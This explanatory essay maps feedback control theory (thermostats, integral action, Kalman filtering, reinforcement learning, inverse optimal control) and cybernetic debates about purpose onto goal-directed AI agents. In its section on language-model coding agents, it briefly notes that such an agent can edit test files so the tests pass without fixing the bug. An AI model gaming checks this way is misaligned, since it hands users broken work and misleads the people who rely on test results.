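# Feedback Control Theory as a Model of Goal-Directed AI Agents

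## What is feedback control, and how does an AI agent fit the description?

Control theory studies systems that measure something, compare the measurement with what someone wants, and act to reduce the difference. Engineers built such systems long before they had a theory of them. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, lists the ancient float valve, which keeps a tank full, a regulator that Cornelis Drebbel designed around 1620 to keep an egg incubator warm, and the spinning-ball governor that held James Watt's steam engine at a nearly steady speed. The theory came in the nineteenth century, when James Clerk Maxwell and others asked why some governors settled to a steady speed while others swung wildly.

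Many researchers now describe AI agents in the same terms. An agent takes in observations, chooses actions, and then observes their effects. (In AI safety, "AI control" refers to a different subject, safeguards against a model that its developers do not trust.) Whether the description is more than an analogy depends on how well each part of a control loop matches something in the agent, so the parts need exact definitions first.

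### The parts of the loop

Take a heated room. Let T be its temperature in degrees Celsius, T_out the temperature outdoors, and u the number of degrees that the heater adds in one time step. In each step the room also loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside:

T(next) = T + 0.1 (T_out − T) + u

The room is the *environment*, or what the controller acts on. Control engineers call it the plant. Its *state* consists of the variables that, together with future inputs, determine how it will evolve. In this simplified room, one number, T, is enough. A thermometer is the *sensor*. The *set point*, the measured temperature the controller tries to maintain, is 20, and the *error* is the set point minus the measurement. The *controller* turns measurements into *actions*, here the setting of u. The outdoor temperature is a *disturbance*, an influence on the room that the controller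 does not choose.

A simple controller heats in proportion to the error:

u = 0.4 (20 − T)

The number 0.4 is the *gain*, the strength of the response to a given error. Because the response reduces the error, this is *negative feedback*. Suppose it is 10 degrees outdoors and the room also starts at 10. The error is 10, the heater adds 4, and the room reaches 14. It then goes to 16, 17 and 17.5, closing half of the remaining distance to 18 at each step. At 18 the error is 2, and the heater adds 0.8 degrees per step while the room loses 0.8, so the temperature stops changing. Engineers call this state an *equilibrium*. The room cannot stay at 20 under this rule, because at 20 the error is zero, the heater is off and the room cools. A higher gain shrinks the shortfall without removing it (0.9 would leave one degree instead of two), and too high a gain makes the loop unstable.

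The arrangement is a *closed loop* because the heater's effect on the room returns to the controller through the thermometer. In an *open loop*, the controller gets no such feedback. For example, an owner who knows the room could fix the heater at u = 1, which exactly replaces what the room loses at 20 degrees when it is 10 outdoors. The room then stays at 20, which is better than the 18 it holds under the proportional feedback rule. But if the outdoor temperature falls to 5, the fixed heater still adds only 1 degree per step and the room cools to 15, while under the proportional rule it cools from 18 to 17.

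So open-loop control works only as well as the designer's knowledge allows, and feedback lets measurement replace some of that knowledge. The Pearson chapter makes the same comparison with cruise control. A car with its throttle fixed for 65 miles per hour slows to 60 on a 1% slope. Feedback makes the slope's effect on speed 101 times smaller, but the car then runs at about 99% of the set speed on level ground. Without feedback, the car also runs 10% too slowly if the engine responds 10% less to the throttle than the designer assumed.

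Feedback control still depends on its sensor. The controller reduces the difference between the measurement and the target, but the measurement can differ from what the owner cares about. One of the textbook's authors put new ovens against the wall that holds his thermostat, and now he gets cold in his study whenever dinner is baking. The chapter also includes a story about a worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a certain reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap.

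### Removing the leftover error

Raising the set point to 22.5 removes the room's two-degree error only when it is 10 degrees outdoors. Under the proportional rule, the room then settles at exactly 20, but when it is 5 outdoors it settles at 19. Like the fixed heater, this correction depends on knowing the conditions in advance. MIT's *Integral Feedback*, a page from a control course, makes the general point that a correction calculated from a model leaves a persistent error whenever the model is wrong.

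*Integral action* is the standard remedy. The controller keeps a running sum of past errors and adds heat in proportion to it:

u = 0.4 (20 − T) + 0.05 × (sum of past errors)

As long as the room is too cold, the sum grows and the heating grows with it. The sum stops changing only when the error is zero, so if the loop settles, it settles at 20. The proportional term then contributes nothing, and the integral term contributes 1.0 degree per step, which is what the room loses. If the outdoor temperature falls to 5, the room dips to about 19.1, errors accumulate, and the room climbs back to 20 with the integral term contributing 1.5. The controller does not measure the outdoor temperature, yet its stored sum now matches the new heat loss. This is a first hint that good control may require something inside the controller that corresponds to the environment.

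According to Stanford's lecture notes *Integral action*, the method eliminates steady error in following the set point and any lasting effect from a constant disturbance, however strongly the plant responds to a steady input. If the heater ages and gives half the heat per unit of fuel, the accumulated error grows until the fuel makes up for it. This works fully only for constant disturbances, because the sum lags behind weather that keeps changing. The notes also warn that too much integral gain destabilises the loop. Most industrial controllers combine the two terms, and some add a third that responds to how fast the error is changing. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a standard textbook, says this third term provides anticipation.

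### Estimating, weighing costs and planning

Suppose the thermometer, which has been perfect so far, is sometimes wrong by a degree. A false reading of 19 in a room at 18 halves the heating, from 0.8 to 0.4, so the sensor's error affects the room's actual temperature. Controllers usually deal with this by acting on an *estimate* of the state. Gupta (2024), in the university course *Autonomous Robotics*, describes a method with two repeating steps. The controller predicts the new state from its last estimate and the action taken, then corrects the prediction with the measurement. In the room, the last estimate is 18 and the heater added 0.8, so the formula for the room predicts 18 again, but the thermometer reads 19. A controller that moves its estimate a quarter of the way toward the reading gets 18.25 and heats by 0.7, close to the correct 0.8. The Kalman filter, the best-known method of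 this kind, uses the expected size of the errors in the model and the sensor to calculate how much weight to give each measurement.

A controller needs to estimate the state when its sensors don't measure all of it. In a real house, for example, heat stored in the walls affects the temperature over the coming hours, but no thermometer measures it. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, note that many physical systems have far more state variables than measured outputs, and more outputs than control inputs.

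A set point also can't express a trade-off, and the owner of the room may want to balance comfort against fuel use. *Optimal control* replaces the set point with a *cost function*, a numerical score of behaviour that the controller minimises over time. Let the cost of each step be (20 − T)² + 25u², so that both discomfort and heating count. With 10 degrees outdoors, holding the room at 20 takes u = 1 and costs 25 per step. Holding it at 18 costs 4 for discomfort and 16 for fuel, 20 in all, and no other steady temperature has a lower cost. An optimal controller therefore lets the room rest at 18, although that number doesn't appear in the cost function. The proportional controller also settled at 18, but for that controller it was a failure to reach the target.

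Finding the best behaviour for a given cost function takes a model of the environment and a lot of computation. *Model predictive control* spreads this computation over time. At every step, the controller uses its model to compare sequences of future actions, picks the best one, carries out only its first action, measures the result, and plans again. *Introduction and Overview* (2019), the opening lecture of a course on the method, uses a racing car to explain why the controller replans. The driver's computer can plan the fastest lap around the other cars on the track, but it has not yet detected the car around the corner. Replanning after each measurement provides feedback, whereas following the first plan to the end without using new measurements would be open-loop control.

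Planning lets a controller act before an error appears, which plain feedback cannot do. Suppose the heater can add at most 1.2 degrees per step and the forecast outdoor temperature tonight is 5 degrees. Under those conditions, the room cannot stay above 17 degrees. A controller that plans with the forecast warms the room in the afternoon, while one that waits for an error starts too late to keep it warm in the evening. The Pearson chapter likens simple feedback to driving in thick fog, when the driver can see only the road directly ahead. Estimation, cost functions and repeated planning are used together in practice, and Murray's *Optimization-Based Control* treats them as one family of methods.

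### Reinforcement learning as control

The designer of every controller described so far knew or assumed how the room behaves. In *reinforcement learning*, a program improves its own behaviour by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, that earns as much reward as possible in the long run. Reward is cost with the sign changed, so for the room it could be minus the comfort-and-fuel score above.

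Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) argued in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* that reinforcement learning belongs inside control theory, and they call the learner "the controller" when they set out the learning problem. They divide control problems into two kinds. In regulation and tracking, the controller follows a set point or path that someone supplies. In optimal control, someone supplies only an objective, and working out the path is part of the problem. Their example of optimal control is a walking robot, where it is easy to ask for forward motion without falling over, but nobody can write down in advance how each limb should move.

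They then turn to *adaptive* controllers, which change their own parameters while they operate. They observe that most of these dealt with tracking, and that the few that dealt with optimal control were nearly all *indirect*. Indirect controllers estimated a model of the environment from data and recomputed the best control rule from the model at every step. Recomputing the rule is easy for a linear tracking problem but very computationally demanding for nonlinear optimal control. They therefore argue for *direct* methods, which improve the control rule without building a model, and conclude that reinforcement learning is one of these methods.

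Their example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had introduced in 1989. The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(x, a) for every state x and action a. The entry estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. After each action the learner observes the reward r and the next state x′, and changes one entry:

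Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions b available in the next state. Suppose the table's entry for heating by 0.8 at 18 degrees is −180, the highest for that temperature, and γ is 0.9. The learner heats by 0.8, the room stays at 18, and the reward is −20. The new estimate is −20 + 0.9 × (−180) = −182. With β at 0.5, the entry moves halfway there, to −181. The bracket works as an error and β as a gain (the paper calls the β values a gain sequence), so there are two feedback loops. The fast one runs from temperature to heating, and the slow one runs from reward to the table that determines the heating. The learner's calculations never use 0.1, the rate at which the room loses heat.

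The argument is hard to fault as a classification, because the objective is that of optimal control, the parameters change during operation, and Q-learning builds no explicit model. Annaswamy and Fradkov, writing three decades later from the perspective of adaptive control, treat the connection as established. They also point to the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that a controller facing an uncertain system must both probe the system to learn about it and act cautiously enough to keep it steady, and that these two jobs interfere with each other. Machine learning researchers call the same tension exploration versus exploitation.

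The guarantees are much narrower than the classification. Sutton and colleagues report that Watkins proved the table converges to the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and the learner must observe the state itself. They say that nobody knew how far such guarantees held once a neural network replaced the table. The word "optimal" describes the method's goal. Barto remarks in *Reinforcement Learning* that, in practice, it usually matters more that a learning system keeps improving than that it ever reaches the optimum.

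Two of the matches between agent and controller are loose, and one of them concerns the state. The theory assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but a real agent's observations may leave out part of it. For example, a table indexed only by room temperature has one entry for heating by 0.8 at 18 degrees, even though the room holds steady when it is 10 degrees outdoors and cools when it is 5. The agent then needs another sensor, or a memory from which it can estimate what it does not observe.

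A reinforcement learning agent has no set point unless the designer builds one into the reward, and the reward is part of the slow loop, training. Once training stops and the policy runs unchanged, only the fast loop remains. The policy still maps observations to actions, but it receives no reward, and the finished agent may contain no part that anyone could identify as its set point.

### A language model agent that edits code

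A language model that receives a question and returns an answer works in an open loop. A *language model agent* runs the model repeatedly, so that it can call tools and read the results. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, describes this change as placing the model inside "a closed-loop control architecture" and outlines a generic loop. Software around the model first turns the user's goal into an initial state. In each round, it assembles a text, called the context, from the current state, stored memory and rules about what the agent may do. The model then proposes a next step, which the software repairs if it breaks a rule. If the step is a tool call, the software executes it and adds the result to the state and the memory. The loop ends when the step is an answer or after a fixed number of rounds. Alenezi draws partly on vendor material and does not use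 it to compare the systems' performance, so the loop is evidence of how engineers design agents rather than of how well the agents work.

*Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes AI researchers for using the word "control" while abstracting away the sensors, actuators and physical dynamics. For a coding agent, we can specify these parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that fails 3 of its 40 tests. The agent reads the failure messages, edits a file, runs the tests again, finds one failure left, and edits again.

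| Part of the loop | Heated room | Reinforcement learning agent | Language model agent editing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The room | Whatever the actions affect, often a simulator | The code, the files and the machine that runs them |
| Sensor | Thermometer | The channel that supplies observations | File reads, error messages, test results |
| State | Temperature | Assumed visible in the basic theory | The condition of the code and machine; the context holds a partial record of it |
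| Set point | 20 degrees | None; reward takes its place | The user's request, or "all tests pass" |
| Error | 20 minus the reading | None in the fast loop | The failing tests, as text |
| Action | Heater setting | The action chosen | An edit or a command |
| Disturbance | Outdoor temperature | Random or unmodelled changes | A colleague's edit, an updated software library |

The sensor and the action fit the description well, but the error fits less well. The room's controller multiplies an error of 2 degrees by the gain to get both the direction and the size of its response. A failing test shows that something is wrong, and perhaps where, but not which way to change the code. The model has to get from the failure to a suitable edit using what it learned in training, and nothing in the loop ensures that the next edit will reduce the number of failures. In the room, the sign of the proportional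 rule ensures that the response reduces the error, as long as the gain is moderate.

The set point is an awkward fit for a different reason. The room's set point is a dial separate from the thermometer, while the coding agent's request is text in the same context as the test results, the file contents and the model's own earlier remarks. No component subtracts one from the other, so any comparison happens inside the model. The request may also ask for more than the tests measure. A user who writes "fix the bug" wants working software, which passing tests usually indicate. Since the agent can often edit the test files too, it can make the tests pass without fixing the bug, like the worker with the thermometer and the cold tap.

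"State" can mean the environment's state, which is the actual condition of the code and the machine, or the context, which is the agent's record of that condition. The record is similar to the estimate in a Kalman filter. It goes out of date when a colleague changes a file that the agent read ten rounds ago, and it stays out of date unless the agent reads the file again. A language model agent has no known rule for correcting its record with every measurement, as a Kalman filter does, though rerunning the tests after each edit partly serves the same purpose. An agent that wrote a long plan and executed it without looking at the results would be acting without feedback, like the fixed heater.

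Schrills and Franke (2026) draw the same correspondence for other tasks in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*. They use one scheme to describe a technician who regulates an industrial oven, an automatic oven controller, and an AI writing assistant. In each case, an input function forms a picture of the current situation, a reference function holds the desired one, and an output function acts on the difference. In the writing assistant, each function can contain its own loops. The assistant may search the web until it has enough material, ask the user about the right tone, or check a doubtful spelling before going on. Schrills and Franke call their model a conceptual framework and a design heuristic, and they leave open whether it predicts anything about users that existing theories do not. The same caution applies to the table above. We can name the parts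 of the coding agent's loop, but so far we have no equation that predicts where it will settle, like the one that yields the room's 18 degrees, 17 degrees, and return to 20.

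## Is goal-directed behaviour the same thing as negative feedback?

The controller in the heated room acts to reduce an error. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) came close to saying that having a goal involves nothing more. Scientists had come to distrust the word *teleology*, which means explanation by ends or purposes, because it seemed to require a future goal to cause a present action. The paper kept the word but used it only for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

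### The 1943 paper

The idea came from an attempt by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. A shell takes time to arrive, so the gun has to point to where the aircraft will be. If the shell needs 10 seconds and the aircraft covers 150 metres a second, that is 1.5 kilometres ahead. The device was meant to predict this position by extrapolating from the aircraft's tracked path. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one. The third author, Arturo Rosenblueth, was a physiologist, and the paper applied the idea to animals and people as well as machines. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

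The paper considers only an object's inputs and outputs. An output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is any outside event that changes the object. The paper leaves the object's internal workings to a different kind of study. This lets an investigator put a torpedo and a cat in the same class, though one is metal and the other mostly protein and water. It also means that a goal must be recognisable from the outside.

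Rosenblueth and colleagues then classify behaviour through successive divisions. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise random. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, but a clock is not, because its movement, though orderly, is not directed toward any particular final condition.

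Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal keep correcting it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before any signal from the frog could reach the snake's muscles. The paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the snake example. Some teleological behaviour is also *predictive*. An amoeba follows the source it responds to without predicting where it will go, while a cat runs to where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, since the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

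The current error turns the torpedo, and the collision comes later as an effect, so none of this needs a cause in the future.

The comparison with machines did more than relabel familiar behaviour, because it also gave physiologists a medical hypothesis to investigate. A feedback loop that overshoots can correct too hard and overshoot further the other way. If the heated room had a gain of 2 and a heater that could also cool, each departure from equilibrium would be 1.1 times the last, on the opposite side. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, behave similarly. When they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to regulate the feedback in purposeful movement.

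### Does the definition fit too much?

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition covered almost anything. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a still object would count as "behaving" if other things moved around it. He also noted that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation". If the word has its ordinary meaning, the object only has to end up in some relationship with something else to meet the definition.

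Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, recounts two of Taylor's cases. The 1943 paper gives a roulette wheel as an example of a machine designed to have no purpose, but adding a weight so that it always stops at the same place would make it purposeful by the paper's definition. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January would also be purposeful, because its final condition coincides exactly with the new year.

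Taylor's deeper objection was that the definition misses what people ordinarily mean by purpose. He thought that an agent with a purpose desires some future state and believes, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that its behaviour will help bring that state about. A record of inputs and outputs need not include that desire or belief.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, appeared alongside Taylor's attack in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. In it, they complained that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". They did make some concessions. According to Nahas, they revised the classification to admit *passive* purposeful behaviour, and put the compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel in that category. They also insisted that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the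 act itself, without studying or guessing at the structure of whatever performed it.

This deals with the roulette wheel only by accepting that it is purposeful in a weak sense. The wheel is still not teleological, because no error signal guides it. The clock is harder to deal with. Presumably it would not return to midnight if someone restarted it, but a record of one breakdown can't show that. Someone would have to interfere with the clock and see what happened. Rosenblueth and Wiener reject the demand to include desire and belief. They wanted a concept that experimenters could apply to both machines and animals, and a definition that required access to beliefs would have defeated that aim.

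### Feedback without a goal

Restricting attention to feedback doesn't keep out the odd cases. Once the heater is off, the heated room closes a tenth of its distance from the outdoor temperature in each step. This has exactly the form of proportional control, with a gain of 0.1 and the outdoor temperature as the set point. The room gives off stored energy, and its loss shrinks as it gets closer to a final condition. Taken literally, the 1943 definition seems to make a cooling room teleological, yet nobody thinks the room is trying to match the outdoor temperature.

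Critics had mostly overlooked this difficulty. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that they had attacked the black-box method and the word "teleological", while both sides accepted "feedback" more or less on intuition. He argued that the concept lacked a clear criterion. The cooling room shows why one is hard to give. We can describe a loop in which temperature determines heat loss and heat loss determines the next temperature. Or we can describe the same facts without a loop, by writing that after n steps the difference between the room's temperature and the outdoor temperature is 0.9ⁿ times what it was at the start.

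The philosopher Ernest Nagel later tried to repair the account. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) summarises his three conditions. A goal-directed system can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes (plasticity), and it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it (persistence). The third condition, "orthogonality", is meant to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl by simple physical law. Okasha calls this condition somewhat obscure, but the intended contrast is fairly clear in the case of a thermostat. Once we know the indoor and outdoor temperatures, physics fixes how much heat the room loses but not how much the heater adds, because an engineer could connect the same heater to the same thermometer with a different gain, or backwards.

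That seems to be a real difference between the thermostat and the marble, but it lies in how their parts are organised, so an observer who records only inputs and outputs will struggle to find it. The biologist Ernst Mayr moved further from the 1943 view. He argued that a process is goal-directed because an evolved program starts and guides it, while feedback improves its precision. Nagel replied that the knee reflex is also programmed but has no goal.

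### Seeking what isn't there

A person can spend an hour hunting for a pin in a house that contains no pins. The behaviour has a goal, but no signal from the pin can guide it. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem of the missing goal against the feedback account in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). It applies especially to the 1943 paper, because that paper requires "signals from the goal" and defines the goal as a relation to another object or event. The passive category in the 1950 reply doesn't cover this case, because the searcher is active.

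The example of searching for a pin is older, and Nahas traces it to Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher who had taught Wiener and who wrote about the purposes of thermostats as early as 1917. In 1918 Perry noticed that the search is related to a hypothetical pin rather than any particular one, as a key might be related to a lock that would fit it if the lock existed. This is sensible, but it puts the goal in the searcher's own tendencies, which strict behaviourism excludes from study.

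One could try to identify a searcher's goal from the outside by saying that the search would stop if a pin turned up. That is probably true, but the search would also stop if the phone rang or the searcher fell asleep, so we still need a reason to count only the pin as success.

### Putting the goal inside the loop

William Powers founded *perceptual control theory*, which places purpose inside the system, and set it out in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. Powers (1978) wrote that the arguments about inner purposes, including the 1943 paper's and his own earlier ones, had all been qualitative and had obviously not settled the issue. *The Things We Do*, a book on purposeful behaviour, adds that early cybernetics never made clear how a system represents a purpose or where the purpose comes from, and that "purpose" is missing from the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* except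 in "purpose tremor", the tremor that makes patients spill their water.

*Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) is a recent statement of the theory. The theory uses the ordinary feedback loop but calls the set point the *reference value*, and Powers claims that an animal carries its own reference value.

On this view, an organism controls its input, varying its movements as much as it must to keep a perception near the reference. Yin borrows an argument for this from the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein. Wind, slopes and the stiffness of a door handle all affect a movement, and they differ every time, so the organism has to vary its output to get the same result. If someone recorded the signals your nerves sent to your muscles on the walk home and replayed them tomorrow, those signals would not take you home.

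This helps explain how someone can search for a pin that isn't there. The searcher has a reference, roughly "pin in hand", and a perception that doesn't match it, whether or not a pin exists. Similarly, a controller with a set point of 20 degrees keeps heating at full power on a night when the heater is too weak to get the room above 17. The set point can control the heating without a 20-degree room existing anywhere. A coding agent can also look for a bug in a program that has none, because the user's request is already in its context.

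This locates the goal without explaining the search, since the error "no pin" gives no hint of which drawer to open.

Powers explained how simple loops could produce elaborate behaviour by arranging them in a hierarchy, where the output of a higher loop sets the reference of a lower one. When someone who feels cold turns a thermostat from 20 to 22, the person is the higher loop, controlling a feeling of warmth by setting the reference for the thermostat's reading. Inside the body, a loop for getting a drink would set references for the position of the hand, and the loops controlling the hand would set references for the muscles. The higher loops have to work more slowly because the lower ones need time to reach each new reference. This fits the 1943 paper's observation that a person who picks up a glass chooses a purpose and leaves the muscles to follow.

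### The test for the controlled variable

If references are inside the system, an observer needs some way to find them, and Powers proposed an experiment for this. The experimenter guesses which variable the system controls, predicts how far a disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the change, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, the experimenter finds the action that cancels the effect and checks that the system can sense the variable, because blocking that sense should stop the cancelling.

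Suppose an observer doesn't know what the heating controller with integral action is for. When the outdoor temperature falls from 10 to 5, a heater stuck at its old setting would let the room cool to 15, but this one brings it back to 20, so room temperature passes the test. Steady fuel use, another possible goal, fails because heating rises from 1.0 to 1.5.

If a lamp makes the sensor read 2 degrees too high, a thermostat set to 20 degrees will keep the reading at 20 and the room at 18. The thermostat controls its sensor's reading rather than the room's temperature, which is what Powers meant by the control of perception.

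With the plain proportional controller, control is a matter of degree. If the heater were stuck, the same fall in outdoor temperature would cool the room from 18 to 13 degrees. With the controller working, the room cools only to 17, so the loop cancels four-fifths of the effect. The room's resting temperature is below the set point, which an observer can work out from the heating. The heater adds 0.8 at 18 degrees and 1.2 at 17, and a line through those two points reaches zero heating at 20, so the set point is 20 even though the room has never reached that temperature.

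The test also handles the counterexamples to the 1943 definition. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back, and an unheated room drifts toward the outdoor temperature, but the physical prediction already includes both changes, so there is nothing left for a controlling action to explain. The clock that stopped at midnight can be tested by restarting it and checking whether anything opposes the change.

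An example from biology uses nearly the same procedure. Some freshwater plankton swim up and down over the course of a day, and the philosopher Larry Wright said their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Experimenters can find this out with artificial lights. Wright thought the plankton benefited from a steady oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators. Either way, the variable an animal controls can differ from the benefit of controlling it.

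Still, the test works only when control succeeds. The person hunting for a nonexistent pin never brings the perception to its reference, so there is no steady value to disturb. Perceptual control theory can describe that case, but its main experimental method is of little use there. Later work has proposed more formal ways to ascribe goals to a system from the outside. Some goals may also not be set points at all.

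### How good is the evidence?

Yin makes large claims for the theory. He says that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not know how control systems actually operate, and that their 1943 models were "fatally flawed" as a result. This is hard to believe, since Wiener and Bigelow had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. But his complaint about where the three put the goal is fair.

He also argues that psychologists who look for a function from stimulus to response must fail, because a thermostat's input hardly changes while its output varies a lot. This is a good warning about integral action, where the room settles at 20 whether the heater is adding 1.0 or 1.5, so temperature alone doesn't predict heating. But the claim doesn't hold in general, because the proportional controller's heating is a function of temperature, and the two readings above were enough to recover that function. Noise would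 make this harder in a real house, and a constantly changing reference would make it harder still in an animal.

Perceptual control theory does best in tracking tasks, where a person moves a handle to keep a cursor on a mark while a computer disturbs the cursor. A simple loop can reproduce the hand movements closely. Critics object that the experimenter has chosen the variable and told the person the reference, so a good fit is weak evidence for the theory's upper levels, where the references would be things like honesty or a career. Sympathetic readers have asked how those upper loops form, since evolution is unlikely to have supplied one for a task as specific as locking the front door.

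Another problem with testing the hierarchy is that, as Yin allows, references can change quickly. If a person stops resisting a disturbance, the theorist can say either that the variable was never under control or that a higher loop has just changed its reference. Unless the experimenter has independent evidence of the higher loop, almost any result will fit the theory.

Yin is also too dismissive of prediction. As he says, a thermostat doesn't need to calculate the weather from the colour of the leaves, but a controller with a weak heater does better with a forecast. A snake has to get most of its strike correct before it moves. Feedback doesn't guide the strike, though it may have shaped the aim beforehand or may correct the next attempt. So goal-directed behaviour can run open-loop. Something very like feedback can also occur without a goal, as in a cooling room.

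The psychologist Albert Bandura raised a different objection, that people create discrepancies as well as reduce them. A runner who reaches a target time often sets a harder one, but a system that only reduced its error would have no reason to. A defender of the theory can reply that a higher loop raised the reference because it had an error of its own. This explains each level by the one above it, but the series has to stop somewhere. In a thermostat it stops with the user, and Yin considers this the main difference between existing machines and organisms, whose references are their own. His description of the loop does not explain how organisms come to have their own references, and the loop would run the same way whoever set them.

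## How can one tell what goal a controller has?

Two controllers for the heated room have different goals but rest at the same temperatures. When it is 10 degrees outdoors, both rest at 18, the proportional controller because it falls short of its set point and the optimal controller because it is designed to balance comfort against fuel use. The test for the controlled variable doesn't distinguish them, because whenever the room needs heating, both rest at 16 + 0.2 T_out, where T_out is the outdoor temperature. At 5 degrees outdoors, for example, both rest at 17. From the resting temperatures alone, one observer could conclude that the controller's goal is 20 degrees and it is too weak to reach it, while another could conclude that it is saving fuel.

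Control engineers study a mathematical version of the observers' problem, called *inverse optimal control*. In ordinary optimal control, they are given a cost function and find the best control law for it. In the inverse problem, they have the control law and look for cost functions under which it would be the best.

### Working backwards from a control law

Rudolf Kalman, after whom engineers named the Kalman filter, posed this problem in 1964. He considered linear systems, whose rate of change is a weighted sum of state and action, and quadratic costs, which add up squares. One state variable is enough to show the difficulty. Let x be a system's departure from where it should be, and let it move according to

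dx/dt = x + u

With no action (u = 0), x grows exponentially, like the lean of a broom balanced on a palm. The controller pushes back with gain k:

u = −kx

This gives dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so any gain above 1 stabilises the system. An observer who has measured k might guess that the controller minimises the total over time of

q x² + r u²

where q is the price of deviation and r, a positive number, is the price of effort. Starting from x₀, a controller with gain k runs up a total cost of (q + rk²)x₀² / 2(k − 1). Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero shows which prices make a given gain the cheapest:

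q/r = k(k − 2)

The same gain is still optimal among all ways of bringing x to zero, including those that don't use a constant gain. So a controller with a gain of 3 behaves as if a unit of squared deviation mattered three times as much as a unit of squared effort. A gain of 2 implies q = 0, so that controller behaves as if only effort mattered, and it uses the least effort that will stop x from growing without limit.

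A gain between 1 and 2 stabilises the system but implies a negative q/r, as if deviation were rewarded. At a gain of 1.5, for example, q/r = −0.75. The deviation lasts longer than it would at a gain of 2, so the controller has to keep pushing for longer, and its total effort is 2.25 x₀² rather than 2 x₀². Because a gain of 1.5 does worse on both deviation and effort, no cost that penalises the two separately can make it the best choice. Kalman showed more generally that only some stabilising laws are optimal for a cost of this kind. So far, then, a measurement could refute the claim that the controller minimises a quadratic cost.

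It stops being refutable once the observer may use a wider class of costs. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that every linear system with *nondynamic* feedback, where the action depends only on the current state, is optimal for some quadratic cost, provided the cost may include a cross term, a product of state and action. If the cost may also include rates of change of the action, sufficiently smooth linear controllers with a memory are optimal too, and integral action is a controller of that type. For the one-variable system, a suitable cost is easy to write down:

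(u + kx)²

This is never negative, and it is zero whenever u = −kx. It can be written for any gain k, including gains below 1 that let x grow without bound, so saying that a controller minimises it only restates that the controller follows u = −kx.

It would be nice to dismiss this cost as a trick and keep the respectable one. For a gain of 3 and r = 1, however, the equation of motion gives

3x² + u² = (u + 3x)² − d(3x²)/dt

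The last term adds up to 3x₀² for every control that brings x to zero. The sensible objective and the empty one therefore differ by a constant among those controls, so they rank all the possible behaviours in the same order, including the mistakes. An observer can't find out which objective the controller has by watching it for longer.

### One behaviour, many objectives

Adding state variables makes the cost harder to identify, even without cross terms. If a system has ten state variables and one action, and the observer already knows the weight on effort, a quadratic cost on the state still has 55 independent coefficients, while the control law supplies only ten gains. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, built an estimator that converges on the true gain as data accumulate. They conclude that the true cost cannot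 be recovered in general, but leave open whether it can be for some particular systems.

A controller's goal is easier to identify when it works towards a fixed end time, because its gain changes as the end approaches and each change gives more evidence. For systems that move in discrete steps, *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that only one state cost fits if the observer knows how the closed loop behaves at every step and the run has at least n + 2 time points, where n is the number of state variables. For continuous-time systems, *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) describes all the costs that yield the same changing gain, and there is sometimes more than one. Most of this work assumed that the observer knows the penalty on control effort. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues,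 2025) drops that assumption and gives conditions under which the data still determine the goal.

These results are valid, but they all assume that the controller minimises a quadratic cost of a stated form. The observer has to supply that form, which rules out (u + kx)².

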